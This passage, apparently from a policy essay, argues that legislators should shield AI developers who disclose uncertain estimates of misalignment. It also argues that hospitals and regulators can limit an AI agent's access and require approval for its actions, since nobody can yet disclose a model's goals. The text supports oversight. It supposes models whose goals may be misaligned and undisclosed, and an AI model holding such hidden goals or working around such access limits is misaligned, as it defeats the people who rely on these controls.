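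A rule should also protect companies that admit uncertainty. If writing "we have not established this" exposes a developer to more legal risk than a vague assurance does, lawyers will remove the admission. SB 53 already excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and legislators could specify that this protection covers estimates of misalignment when the company discloses the evidence behind them.

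Even with a perfect report of this kind, a regulator or buyer would have to decide without knowing the model's goals. METR's reviewers were in that position, and they based their judgment mainly on how much damage the model could do. A hospital could take a similar approach by limiting which systems an AI agent can reach and which actions it can take without approval. Its decision would then depend less on the agent's goals, which nobody can yet disclose.
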